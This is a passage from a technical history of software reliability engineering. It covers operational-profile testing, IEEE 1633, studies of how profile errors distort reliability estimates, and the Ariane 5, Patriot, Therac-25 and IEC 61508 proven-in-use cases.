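The absence of serious outages is better evidence of reliability, because it comes from real use and needs no assumed profile. If 2,000 systems had each run for two years without a serious outage, the average rate would be below one per system in about 1,300 years, with 95 percent confidence. This figure is an average over Definity's customers at the time, and it does not show which of the changes produced it.

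### From an aerospace practice to IEEE 1633

Musa's course slides *Why SRE?* (1999) cite outside recognition as well as AT&T's approval. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published R-013, a recommended practice for software reliability, in 1993. IEEE revised it as IEEE 1633, which it approved in March 2008. According to the scope statement reproduced by GlobalSpec, the revision covers advances since 1992, including models for networked systems, and its principles apply in any industry.

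An annex to the 2008 edition explains how an estimate from testing depends on the profile. IEEE (2008) prefers growth models to other ways of predicting reliability because they use failures of the running program. But it warns that software "learns to pass its tests" as programmers fix the faults that the tests reveal. Customers benefit only if the tests adequately represent their use, so the quality of testing depends on how well the testers know and reproduce the customer's operational profile.

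The annex gives no way to correct for an uncertain profile or to widen the confidence limits. It recommends combining several models, but they do not account for the uncertainty either. One of them, by Samuel Keene, predicts the number of faults before testing starts, based on the maturity of the developers' process. It assumes 5 faults per thousand lines for the least mature organisations and 0.5 for the most mature. To turn faults into failures, the user of the model enters the hours of use per week and the percentage of installations likely to encounter a given fault. These two numbers are a very simple profile, averaged over all customers.

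The annex also describes missing or mistaken requirements as the main source of failures in the field. Tests check a program against its specification, so they cannot reveal what the specification left out. Even tests drawn from a perfect profile would record such a failure as a success, because their expected results would be wrong.

IEEE approved a new edition in September 2016. In its planning stage, engineers are to identify the operational profile while they describe the system, before they define its failures. IEEE (2017) includes an elevator example from Peter Lakey's *Operational Profile Testing* and lists a reliability demonstration test among the procedures for deciding whether to release software. The edition is still meant to determine whether software meets a reliability objective, but it adds an analysis of the ways software can fail, more models for use before testing, and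 methods for incremental development. It does not certify software or the processes that produce it.

IEEE authorised a further revision in November 2022 and lists the project as active. The 2016 edition is still in force. IEEE reviews each of its standards at least every ten years, and warns that one left unrevised for longer does not wholly reflect the state of the art.

### How far the practice spread

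Software reliability engineering was also adopted outside AT&T. James Tierney reported in a conference keynote that, according to a survey in late 1997, half of Microsoft's software development groups had applied it, including those working on Windows and Word. They saw better test coverage, better estimates of the testing they needed, useful criteria for release, and better reviews of specifications. Musa, who relays these results, does not say how many of the groups had built an operational profile, and he does not list a lower failure rate for customers among the benefits. He also counted more than 50 published articles by users of the method, but companies rarely publish accounts of a method failing.

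Evidence of use today is mostly indirect. Universities were still teaching the routine in the 2010s, as Briand's slides and Williams's tutorial show. Briand also lists its drawbacks, including that usage is hard to model and that very high reliability would require years of testing. The commercial testing method TMAP includes operational profiles and credits Musa with the idea. But its profiles give the probability of a user's next action when the system is in a given condition, so they are closer to Whittaker's usage chains than to Musa's list of operations. The continuing work on IEEE 1633 shows that some engineers still want a standard, but it doesn't show how many projects follow one.

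Vendors can now measure use far more easily than AT&T could. Products connected to the internet can automatically send the vendor records of their use, known as telemetry. If an operation makes up 1 percent of use, a million recorded demands would give its share with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points.

Telemetry removes most of the guesswork about customers who send records, but not about the others. Suppose customers who have switched reporting off account for 20 percent of the invoicing program's use, and foreign invoice exports make up 5 percent of their demands, compared with 1 percent for other customers. The true share is then 1.8 percent, but the telemetry will show 1 percent however many records arrive. The records can also omit important details. A log that counts exports without noting the currency would give no warning of the fault in foreign exports, and automatic crash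 reports will not include an invoice with the wrong total. A log from the current release also cannot show how often customers will use a feature introduced in the next one.

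## Experiments on wrong profiles, 1994 to 1996

A vendor can use telemetry to measure how far an assumed profile was from real use, but only after customers have the product. Engineers in the early 1990s usually had to test with a profile they knew was rough. Between 1994 and 1996, three studies examined how much harm an error in the profile does.

### The size of the error

Suppose operation *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of demands in the assumed profile and *q*ᵢ in real use, and fails with probability *f*ᵢ. The difference between the true failure probability θ and the estimate is then

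$$\theta-\hat{\theta}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,f_i$$

An operation's contribution to the error in the overall failure probability is the error in its share of usage multiplied by its own failure probability. An operation that never fails contributes nothing, however wrong its share is. If all operations have the same failure probability, the errors cancel, because the shares in both profiles add up to 1 and one operation can gain share only if others lose it.

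The total variation distance *d* between the two profiles is half the sum of the absolute differences |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|. It is the share of demands that the assumed profile assigns to the wrong operations. The operations that testers underestimated gain *d* in total, which adds at most *d* times the highest failure probability. The operations they overestimated lose *d*, which removes at least *d* times the lowest. The error therefore has a limit:

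$$|\theta-\hat{\theta}|\le d\,(f_{\max}-f_{\min})$$

For example, a program might have two operations, which fail with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.02. If testers assume that the second makes up 1 percent of use, they estimate a failure probability of 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.0003. If it actually makes up 5 percent of use, the true failure probability is about 0.0011. Here *d* is 0.04 and the operations' failure probabilities differ by 0.0199, so the limit is about 0.0008, which equals the error. The error always equals the limit when there are two operations, and is usually smaller when there are more.

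An error of 0.0008 means less than one extra failure in a thousand demands, but the program fails 3.7 times as often as the testers estimated. A small *d* does not limit this ratio. If the testers left out the only operation that fails, they estimate a failure probability of zero, however small *d* is. Littlewood and Strigini accept that errors in the profile can in theory produce any estimate between 0 and 1.

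### How repairs change the effect

The formula treats the failure probabilities as fixed, so doubling every error in the profile doubles the error in the estimate. During testing, however, programmers repair the faults that the tests reveal, and the test profile influences which faults those are.

The earlier example of a program with 50 faults in its ordering screens and 50 in its reporting screens shows what happens. The customer still divides the time equally between the two sets. For different divisions of the testers' time, the expected results after 20 hours of testing are:

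| Testers' time on ordering | Profile error, *d* | Failures per hour in tests | Failures per hour for the customer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.0 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 1.22 | 2.45 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 4.21 | 6.8 |

The gap between the failure rate in testing and the rate the customer experiences is 0.26 failures an hour when *d* is 0.15, and nearly five times as large when *d* is 0.30. Because the testers mistakenly neglect the reporting screens, more faults survive there and the testers rarely see them.

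The table also shows that testing with a wrong profile makes the program less reliable and the estimate of its reliability wrong. With 80 percent of the testing on ordering, the customer gets 2.45 failures an hour instead of the 1.35 that an accurate profile would have given. The testers measure only 1.22 failures an hour, half of what the customer sees.

### Musa's analysis of field failure intensity

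Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, analysed how errors in the operational profile affect the failure intensity that customers experience with the delivered program. This effect can be small even when the testers' estimate is poor.

In the example, small errors in the profile have little effect on field failure intensity. If the testers spend 55 percent of their time on ordering instead of 50, the customer sees 2 percent more failures, and at 60 percent, 8 percent more. An equal split is best for this customer, and near that split, the extra faults found in one set of screens nearly make up for those missed in the other. The same reasoning supports Musa's claim that a rough profile is better than none, but it does not extend to large errors. If the testers spend 95 percent of their time on ordering, the customer sees more than three times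 as many failures as with an accurate profile.

### Simulations on random flow graphs

In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego studied how errors in the operational profile affect reliability estimates. A software tool generated simulated programs as random flow graphs, which show the parts of a program and how control can pass between them. The tool also introduced the errors into the profile and calculated the reliability estimates.

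They examined four growth models: Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model, the Goel-Okumoto model, and two versions of these models that also use test coverage. In the Goel-Okumoto model, as in Musa's basic model, failure intensity falls exponentially with time.

The error in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. In *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Garg and colleagues reported the same for the two models without coverage. Both papers call for research on more robust models. Coverage data are unlikely to solve the problem, because they show which code testers have run, not how often customers will run it.

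Because the relation is nonlinear, an engineer cannot predict the effect of a large profile error by scaling up the effect of a small one. Repairs could cause the nonlinearity, as in the table, but so could loops in a program, even without repairs. Suppose a loop repeats with probability 0.8 after each pass, so that it runs five times on average, and each pass fails once in 1,000 times. About 0.50 percent of runs then fail. Raising the probability of repeating to 0.85 increases this to 0.66 percent, and raising it to 0.90 increases it to 0.99 percent. The second increase of five percentage points adds about twice as many failures as the first.

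A simulation lets researchers vary the profile error freely and repeat the experiment on many programs. But a random graph may not resemble real software. In real programs, faults may be concentrated in difficult or rarely used functions, and developers may also misjudge how often those functions are used.

### An experiment with known faults

Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs. testing accuracy*, applied several growth models while testing a software system whose faults they already knew. They could therefore measure how reliability actually grew and compare it with the models' estimates, whereas engineers on an ordinary project can compare an estimate only with later failures. Pasquini and colleagues repeated the comparison for various operational profiles to see the effect of a possible error in the profile.

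In the experiment, profile errors did not heavily affect the growth models' predictive accuracy, though this result depended on how accurately the system had been tested. This is good evidence that a growth model can tolerate some profile error on a real system. The experiment cannot establish that other systems are equally tolerant, because it used only one, with its own arrangement of faults.

### Why the results seem to disagree

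Chen and colleagues found that the error grows nonlinearly, while Pasquini and colleagues found no heavy effect. Both findings can be true, because an error can grow nonlinearly and still be small over the profiles that Pasquini and colleagues tested. In the table, an experiment that stopped at *d* = 0.15 would show little harm, while one that continued to 0.45 would show a great deal.

The way researchers generate the errors also matters. Suppose a program has 100 operations, and testers assume that each makes up 1 percent of use. Ten of them fail once in 100 demands and the others never fail, so the estimated failure probability is 0.001. In real use, half of the operations each make up 1.5 percent of demands and the other half 0.5 percent, which makes *d* 0.25. If the operations are assigned to the halves at random, the true failure probability is between 0.0009 and 0.0011 about two-thirds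 of the time, because most of the errors cancel. If the testers underestimated the use of all ten faulty operations, it is 0.0015. The maximum for a *d* of 0.25 is 0.0035, which occurs when all the misplaced demands belong to faulty operations.

Random errors are therefore much less harmful than errors that share a cause. For example, testers who base a profile on experienced users may underestimate how often beginners make each kind of mistake, and the code that handles mistakes may also contain the most faults. Weyns and Runeson (2005), in *Sensitivity of system reliability to usage profile changes*, later used a Markov model to estimate separately a system's maximum sensitivity to one change in usage and its statistical sensitivity to many independent changes.

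Another difference is how many faults programmers have already removed. If the testers of the ordering and reporting screens spend 80 percent of their time on ordering, the failure rate starts at 10 an hour for both the tests and the customer, so the profile error has no effect at first. After 20 hours, the rate is 1.22 in the tests and 2.45 for the customer. After 100 hours, the rates are 0.037 and 0.092. The difference has fallen from 1.23 to 0.055 failures an hour, but the ratio has risen from 2.0 to 2.5. A researcher who measures the difference would conclude that thorough testing makes the profile less important, while one who measures the ratio would conclude the opposite. This is one way the quality of testing can affect the result, as it did for Pasquini and colleagues.

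The location of the faults can reverse the direction of the error in the estimate. Suppose the testers spend 95 percent of their 20 hours on ordering, and all 100 faults are in the ordering screens. The failure rate is 0.42 an hour in the tests and 0.22 for the customer, so the estimate is too pessimistic by a factor of about two. If the profile error is the same but all 100 faults are in the reporting screens, the rate is 0.82 in the tests and 8.2 for the customer, ten times the estimate.

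An engineer who knows only *d* therefore cannot tell how wrong an estimate is. In 1997, Littlewood and Strigini noted claims that the profile errors likely in practice usually have small effects, but they thought there was too little experience for a tester to know in advance which approximations were safe.

### Hamlet's objection

All these comparisons need a true profile as well as an assumed one. Dick Hamlet, a computer scientist who had long criticised software reliability theory, doubted that engineers could obtain the true profile. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (1985), he proposed a way to calculate how many tests would guarantee a program's correctness with a given probability. He contrasted it with theories that predict behaviour by sampling a "supposed" operational distribution. In *Are we testing for true reliability?* (1992), he gave several reasons why conventional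 reliability theory had failed in software engineering.

*Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, by Hamlet, Mason and Woit, says that users can rarely supply profile data and that an engineer can at best estimate how often broad classes of input occur. People struggle even with those estimates, and usually know nothing about the frequencies within each class. The developer of a component that other companies will build into their own systems cannot know its profile at all, because the profile depends on the system's users, the component's place in the system, and what the other components do to the data before it arrives. The paper adds that no standard test profile would be justified either, because use may be concentrated on a few inputs.

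The proposed solution is to publish a data sheet that lists a component's failure rate for each class of input. The system's designer later supplies the weights for those classes, as in Brown and Lipow's reweighting. The new step is to calculate how each component changes the profile that the next one receives.

In their example, component A takes a whole number *x*, computes the square root of |*x* − 13|, and passes the result to component B. A's inputs are negative 30 percent of the time, zero 10 percent and positive 60 percent. The designer runs A on 1,000 random negative numbers and 1,000 random positive ones, and finds from these runs that about 76 percent of A's results are above 100. B's data sheet lists a failure rate of 0.02 for inputs above 100 and zero for inputs from 1 to 100, so B's reliability in this system is about 0.985.

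Component A's data sheet gives failure rates of 0.01 for negative inputs, zero for an input of zero, and 0.001 for positive inputs, which makes its reliability 0.996. The published calculation gives 0.896 because it mistakenly treats A as always failing on zero. The reliability of the two components in sequence should therefore be 0.981, not the published 0.883. The mistake does not affect the method, but it shows how much one input class can change the result.

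The method still needs an assumption about how inputs are distributed within each class. Hamlet and colleagues treat all inputs in a class as equally likely, because they see no justification for any other assumption. Suppose two systems send A only positive numbers. In one, the numbers are always between 14 and 113, so A's results never exceed 10 and B never fails. In the other, the numbers are always above 11,000, so A's results are always above 100 and B fails on 2 percent of those results. The method predicts a failure rate of 1.7 percent for B in both systems.

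Littlewood and Strigini, who recommend statistical testing, agree with part of the objection. They say many programs have no single operational profile, because there are as many profiles as ways of using the program. A new product has no record of use, and people often use information systems in ways the designers did not foresee. Adding a feature can also change how often people use the existing ones. For some critical systems, they advise engineers to treat even a slightly modified program as new and estimate its profile again.

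### Testing with several profiles

If engineers cannot find the true profile, they can test with several plausible ones. Littlewood and Strigini suggest using the average result as a best guess for a new installation that nobody has reason to consider unusual, and the worst result among the known environments for a more cautious prediction. They add that a vendor often needs both figures, the average to forecast the total cost of failures and the worst to check that no customer will find the product unusable.

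For a fixed program, θ is a weighted sum of the failure probabilities, so any mixture of the tested profiles must give a result between the lowest and the highest. A customer of the invoicing program whose demands are a mixture of the shop's and the bookkeeper's will have a failure rate between 0.0014 and 0.0072. How well the range covers other customers depends on which profiles the engineers chose, and the importer's rate of 0.0702 is far outside it.

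Reliability estimates normally leave out tests that engineers choose by hand to investigate a suspected weakness. Littlewood and Strigini mention that engineers could include only the ones that fail, a simpler precaution that reduces the risk of a small profile error making the estimate too optimistic. If 3 of 10,000 random tests fail and 2 of 50 hand-picked tests fail, the estimated probability of failure rises from 0.0003 to 0.0005. This margin for small errors would not have been enough in the example with two operations, where the true figure was 0.0011.

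### Reporting a range

Another approach is to include uncertainty about the profile in the calculation. Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram (2004), in *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty*, treat each component's reliability and the probability of each transfer between components as uncertain, with a mean and a variance. From these they calculate the mean and variance of the whole system's reliability, using the formula from Cheung's model of program modules.

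To a first approximation, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)\approx\sum_i a_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)+\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_{ij})+2\sum_i\sum_{j<k} b_{ij}b_{ik}\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_{ij},p_{ik})$$

where *R*ᵢ is the reliability of component *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that control passes from *i* to *j*. The coefficients *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢⱼ measure how much the system's reliability changes when one of these quantities changes slightly. The last term is necessary because the probabilities of leaving a component add up to 1, so if one is higher than expected, others must be lower. Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram's earlier version of the method assumed that all the quantities were independent, and so could not include uncertainty about the profile. They also give more accurate formulas with further terms.

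Suppose engineers believe that the second operation in the two-operation program makes up 3 percent of use, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The mean failure probability is then 0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.015 × 0.0199, or 0.0003. If the failure probability of the second operation is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the total standard deviation rises only slightly, to 0.00033. Most of the uncertainty comes from the profile, so the engineers would learn more from studying their customers than from running more tests.

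The true value of 0.0011 is a little over one standard deviation above this estimate. But if the engineers had been more confident, and had put the second operation at 1 percent of use with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, they would have reported 0.0003 with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The true value would have been eight standard deviations above their estimate. Hamlet's objection therefore applies to this method too, because engineers who do not know the profile may not know how uncertain to be about it.

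Peter Bishop took a different approach, with a bound on the failure probability that engineers can rescale for a new profile.

### Measuring use after release

Once customers have the program, the vendor can record how they use it and correct the weights, as Littlewood and Strigini suggest for programs made of modules.

The correction can be much faster than waiting for failures. Suppose the vendor of the program with two operations logs 1,000 demands and finds that 50 are for the second operation. If the two failure probabilities are accurate, the new estimate is 0.0011 with a standard error of 0.00014. The program would probably fail only about once in those demands, far too few times to estimate the rate. The vendor would need about 58,000 demands to get an equally precise estimate by counting failures.

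Reweighting is valid only if each operation is as likely to fail for customers as it was in testing, so the vendor should also compare the predicted number of failures with the number that customers report. If customers report many more failures than predicted from the updated profile, they are probably using the operations differently from the testers, or the oracle missed failures during testing.

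Whoever approves a system such as reactor protection software for service needs a reliability figure before there is any use to measure. Littlewood and Strigini still recommend statistical testing for critical systems, because it can reveal badly unreliable software. They cite a synchronisation fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch and had a more than 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on a mission. A fault with a chance of exactly 1 in 100 would go undetected in 300 realistic tests only about 5 percent of the time. If a wrong profile made each test half as likely to trigger the fault, testers would need 600 tests to have the same chance of finding it.

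## Ariane 5 and software proven in another use, 1996 onward

Engineers sometimes rely on a program's record in an earlier product instead of testing it under an assumed profile. The record comes from real use, so nobody has to guess a profile, but it reflects only how the earlier product was used. On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight because of guidance software that had never failed in this way on its predecessor, Ariane 4.

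### The loss of flight 501

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of an independent inquiry board. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement. The two had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The main computer used the active system's data to steer the rocket and would switch to the standby if the active system failed.

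About 30 seconds after lift-off, the standby unit tried to convert a number called the horizontal bias from 64-bit floating point to a 16-bit signed integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the maximum for such an integer, so the conversion caused an error and the unit shut down. The active unit failed in the same way less than a tenth of a second later and sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, and aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

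Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, estimates that the failure cost about 370 million dollars and delayed the programme by a year.

### Why nobody caught the overflow

The engineers knew that conversions like this one could fail. They also aimed to use no more than 80 percent of the unit's processing capacity, so they did not protect every conversion. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they believed each had either a physical limit or a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this, but the source code did not record the reason. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check that belief.

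The overflow occurred in a function that the rocket no longer needed. Before launch, while the rocket stands still, this function aligns the unit by finding the direction of gravity and of north. On Ariane 4 it continued for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could resume without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepares for launch differently and does not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the overflow.

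No test before the flight combined the real software with the new trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial unit's specification, so the supplier did not test the unit on that trajectory. The project later simulated many complete Ariane 5 flights, but used software models in place of the inertial units. An earlier plan had included the real units, but the engineers dropped them in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified and partly because the simulator's test signals were not precise enough. Lions accepts these reasons as technically valid, but considers a less precise test of the whole system better than leaving the units out. After the accident, simulations with the real software and the recorded trajectory reproduced the failure.

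### The same fault under two profiles

If one flight counts as one demand, the fault's failure region is the set of trajectories on which the horizontal bias exceeds 32,767 while the alignment function is running. Ariane 4's trajectories stayed outside this region with a margin. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and its normal trajectory lay inside the region. The probability that a flight would trigger the fault therefore rose from almost zero to almost one, although the conversion code had not changed.

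More Ariane 4 flights would not have shown how reliable the software was on Ariane 5, because none would have followed an Ariane 5 trajectory. A hundred flights without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the failure probability on Ariane 4 was below 3 percent, and 10,000 would lower that limit to 0.03 percent, but both limits would apply only to Ariane 4. Brown and Lipow's reweighting would not have worked either, because it needs results from every class of input. The Ariane 4 record was still useful evidence about the alignment function on the ground, where its inputs were much the same for both rockets.

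The standby unit gave no protection because it ran the same software as the active unit and measured the same motion, which triggered the same fault in both. Two units that each fail with a probability of 0.001 per flight would both fail on one flight in a million only if their failures were independent. Le Lann points out that adding more identical units would not have saved the flight.

### Competing explanations

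The board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the inertial unit's software. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call it a "reuse specification error". They defend the engineers' decision to leave out the check because the analysis behind it was correct for Ariane 4. In their view, the mistake was to reuse the routine without a precise statement of what it required. They recommend that every reusable routine carry a contract, including a precondition that its inputs must satisfy. Here the precondition would have set a maximum for the horizontal bias, and reviewers would probably have noticed that Ariane 5 could exceed it.

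Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts this. The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer suggest applies to an integer, but the error occurred while the software was producing that integer, so the check would have come too late. That mistake is easy to correct, but Garlington's more important objection is that the reviewers would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to see whether the precondition held, and the partners had deliberately left the trajectory out of the specification. Automatic checks during tests would not have helped either, because the tests of the real unit did not use that trajectory. A test of the integrated system would have found the fault without any contract.

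Garlington is right that a contract is not enough. A contract states which inputs a routine can handle, but engineers also need the operational profile to know which inputs will arrive. A written limit would still have given the Ariane 5 team a reason to compare the two trajectories. The board recommended both identifying the assumptions hidden in the code and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

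Le Lann denies that this was a software error at all, because the range of horizontal velocities is a matter of physics, which programmers cannot be expected to determine. If a chip had done the conversion with the same 16 bits, the flight would still have failed. Le Lann blames the system engineers' work on the rocket's requirements, the design of its computing system and the size of its components. In *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann later reduces these faults to a single root cause: nobody specified that alignment should stop at lift-off. The title refers to an imaginary rocket with Ariane 5's technology and Ariane 4's need for alignment in flight.

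Le Lann is right that the people who designed the rocket had the missing knowledge, but his claim of a single root cause is less convincing. Stopping the alignment would have saved the flight, but so would a range check or a test with the right trajectory. Stopping it would also have left any other assumptions inherited from Ariane 4 unexamined.

The board also criticised the Ariane programme for habitually planning only for random hardware failures. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception, which makes sense if the hardware has failed and a healthy standby can take over. On flight 501, two healthy units shut down under this rule because of an error in a calculation that was no longer needed. They could have continued to send their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

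This rule explains why the overflow destroyed the rocket. Nobody expected the overflow, mainly because the trajectory was missing. Without it, the engineers could not check their safety margin, the supplier could not run a realistic test, and reviewers had little chance of noticing the problem. The project had also treated software as correct until somebody found a fault in it. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

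### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The time since a program last started can also be part of its operational profile. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the designers had expected the Patriot to defend against aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour and to operate for only a few hours at one location. In the Gulf it faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles an hour, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

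After detecting a missile, the Patriot predicts where the missile will appear next and searches only that area, called the range gate. The prediction uses the system's clock, which counts tenths of a second. Converting this count to a real number with only 24 bits introduces a small error, which grows in proportion to the running time. The range gate moves off target by an amount proportional to both this error and the target's speed.

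| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate for a Scud (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the Scud is outside the range gate and the system can't track it. For an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour, the clock error after four hours would have shifted the gate by only about 9 metres. Testers would not have found the fault if they had restarted the system before every run, which is a sensible way to keep test results independent.

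Israeli crews, who recorded their systems' performance, warned the army on 11 February that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared that these might shut the system down. Army officials confirmed the error and released a correction on 16 February, but they misjudged the operational profile, assuming that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. A restart, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock, but nobody told the crews to restart every few hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

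### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. The company had adapted software from an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines from another, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that could stop a dangerous treatment whatever the software did. The designers of the Therac-25 did not duplicate all of these and relied more on software. Their safety analysis in 1983 excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

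Two of the overdoses occurred at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, which had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before the first of them. Both times, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. If an operator made this correction fast enough, the software set some parts of the machine for the old entry and others for the new one. The hospital's physicist needed practice to type fast enough to reproduce the fault. The operator had become faster with experience, so the machine's use had probably moved towards the failure region without any change in its patients or treatments.

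The Therac-20 contained the same fault. Leveson and Turner relate that at the University of Chicago, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students began to use it, then gave no trouble for months. A physicist there eventually traced the problem to the unusual ways students edited their entries. The protective circuits had kept the beam off, so nobody was injured, and for years nobody recognised the blown fuses as software failures. The Therac-20's record therefore made its software look better than it was, even though users had triggered the fault many times.

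Ariane 5 and the Patriot met inputs that had been rare or absent in earlier use. The Therac-25 also removed a safeguard that its predecessor had, so the same software failure had a far worse result. Comparing how people used the two machines would not have revealed this. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, and that extensive earlier use does not make reused software safe in a new system. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective 30 years later, Leveson adds that software often controls any hardware backups that manufacturers still provide.

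### What IEC 61508 asks for

Companies still want credit for software with a long record. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows existing software to count as "proven in use". According to *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013), the standard's 2010 edition requires only that the specified use be "sufficiently similar" to the earlier one.

The standard assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with a limit on its rate of dangerous failures. For software with a constant failure intensity λ, the probability of running without a failure falls to 5 percent after a time of 3/λ and to 1 percent after 4.6/λ. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use this to calculate how many hours without a failure each level would require for software that runs continuously:

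| Level | Limit on failures per hour | Hours needed for 95% confidence | Hours needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million |

A single unit would need 34 years to accumulate the 300,000 hours required for SIL 1, so vendors have to combine the records of many units. Ariane 4 flights could never have provided enough hours for the alignment function, which ran for about 40 seconds per flight. A hundred flights would add up to little more than an hour.

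The hours also count only under strict conditions. The inputs in the new use must have exactly the same distribution as in the old one. The vendor must have detected every failure, whereas users of the Therac-20 missed some. Earlier operation must not affect later operation, as it did when the Patriot's clock error accumulated. The software must also stay the same. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* notes that this condition alone makes 500,000 hours hard to reach, because an updated version starts again from zero.

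### How similar is similar enough?

Ladkin illustrates the problem with an imaginary temperature sensor. A hundred sensors have run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure, enough for SIL 1 at 99 percent confidence. They normally work at about 100°C. Occasionally something goes wrong, the temperature rises to 500°C, and the operators shut the plant down, which restarts the sensor's software. A new customer's plant reaches such temperatures for a few hours every day without shutting down. The sensor's specification allows this, so an assessor accepts the use as sufficiently similar.

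The vendor has also replaced some chips in the sensor, and the new ones report errors more often in extreme conditions. The software can handle four simultaneous errors twice, but the third time its error log overflows and the software stops. In the old plants, a restart always came before the third time. In the new plant, the sensor fails about every two weeks, which is 300 times the rate that SIL 1 allows.

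Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the two distributions of inputs must therefore be identical, not just similar. In one of their examples, a certain combination of inputs puts a program into a maintenance mode, in which it no longer performs its safety function. The combination never appears in the operating records, and the customer doesn't know about it. If it occurs once in 10,000 hours in the new use, the program will fail at ten times the SIL 1 limit, even though every other input arrives as often as before.

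Only inputs that cause failures matter mathematically, so the two distributions need not be identical, but an assessor who has seen no failures cannot tell which inputs those are. Most people would call two uses that share 99.9 percent of their demands very similar, yet failures on the remaining 0.1 percent could bring the failure rate to one in 1,000 demands, ten times the limit for a claim of one in 10,000. The word "similar" therefore means little unless the standard relates it to the claimed failure rate.

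For complex software, it may be impossible to show that the distributions match. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a customer who has records of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. That is more than enough hours, but what the system does may depend on everything it has received since it started, including the order and timing. Such a sequence will hardly ever occur twice, so the records cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and the new use will almost certainly produce different ones. The same difficulty affects any complex component that many products share, including a language model.

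The assessor may not even know which conditions to compare. Ladkin and Littlewood describe another case, in which developers had tried to avoid depending on satellite navigation signals. When assessors jammed the signals, the software soon stopped working properly.

Strict rules for proven-in-use software can also put careful vendors at a disadvantage. IEC 61508 recommends methods for developing new software but does not require a vendor to demonstrate the resulting failure rate. In Ladkin's story, the vendor corrects the sensor's software and collects another half a million failure-free hours in plants like the new customer's. These are too few hours for SIL 2, so the vendor turns down a customer who needs that level. A competitor gets the order because its product qualifies for SIL 2 through the recommended methods, although its much poorer records give weaker evidence about the failure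 rate.

Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a system safety mailing list, reports that the German national committee responsible for the standard considered the 2010 criteria inappropriate. By 2015 an IEC project was drafting separate requirements for proven-in-use software as IEC/TS 61508-3-1.

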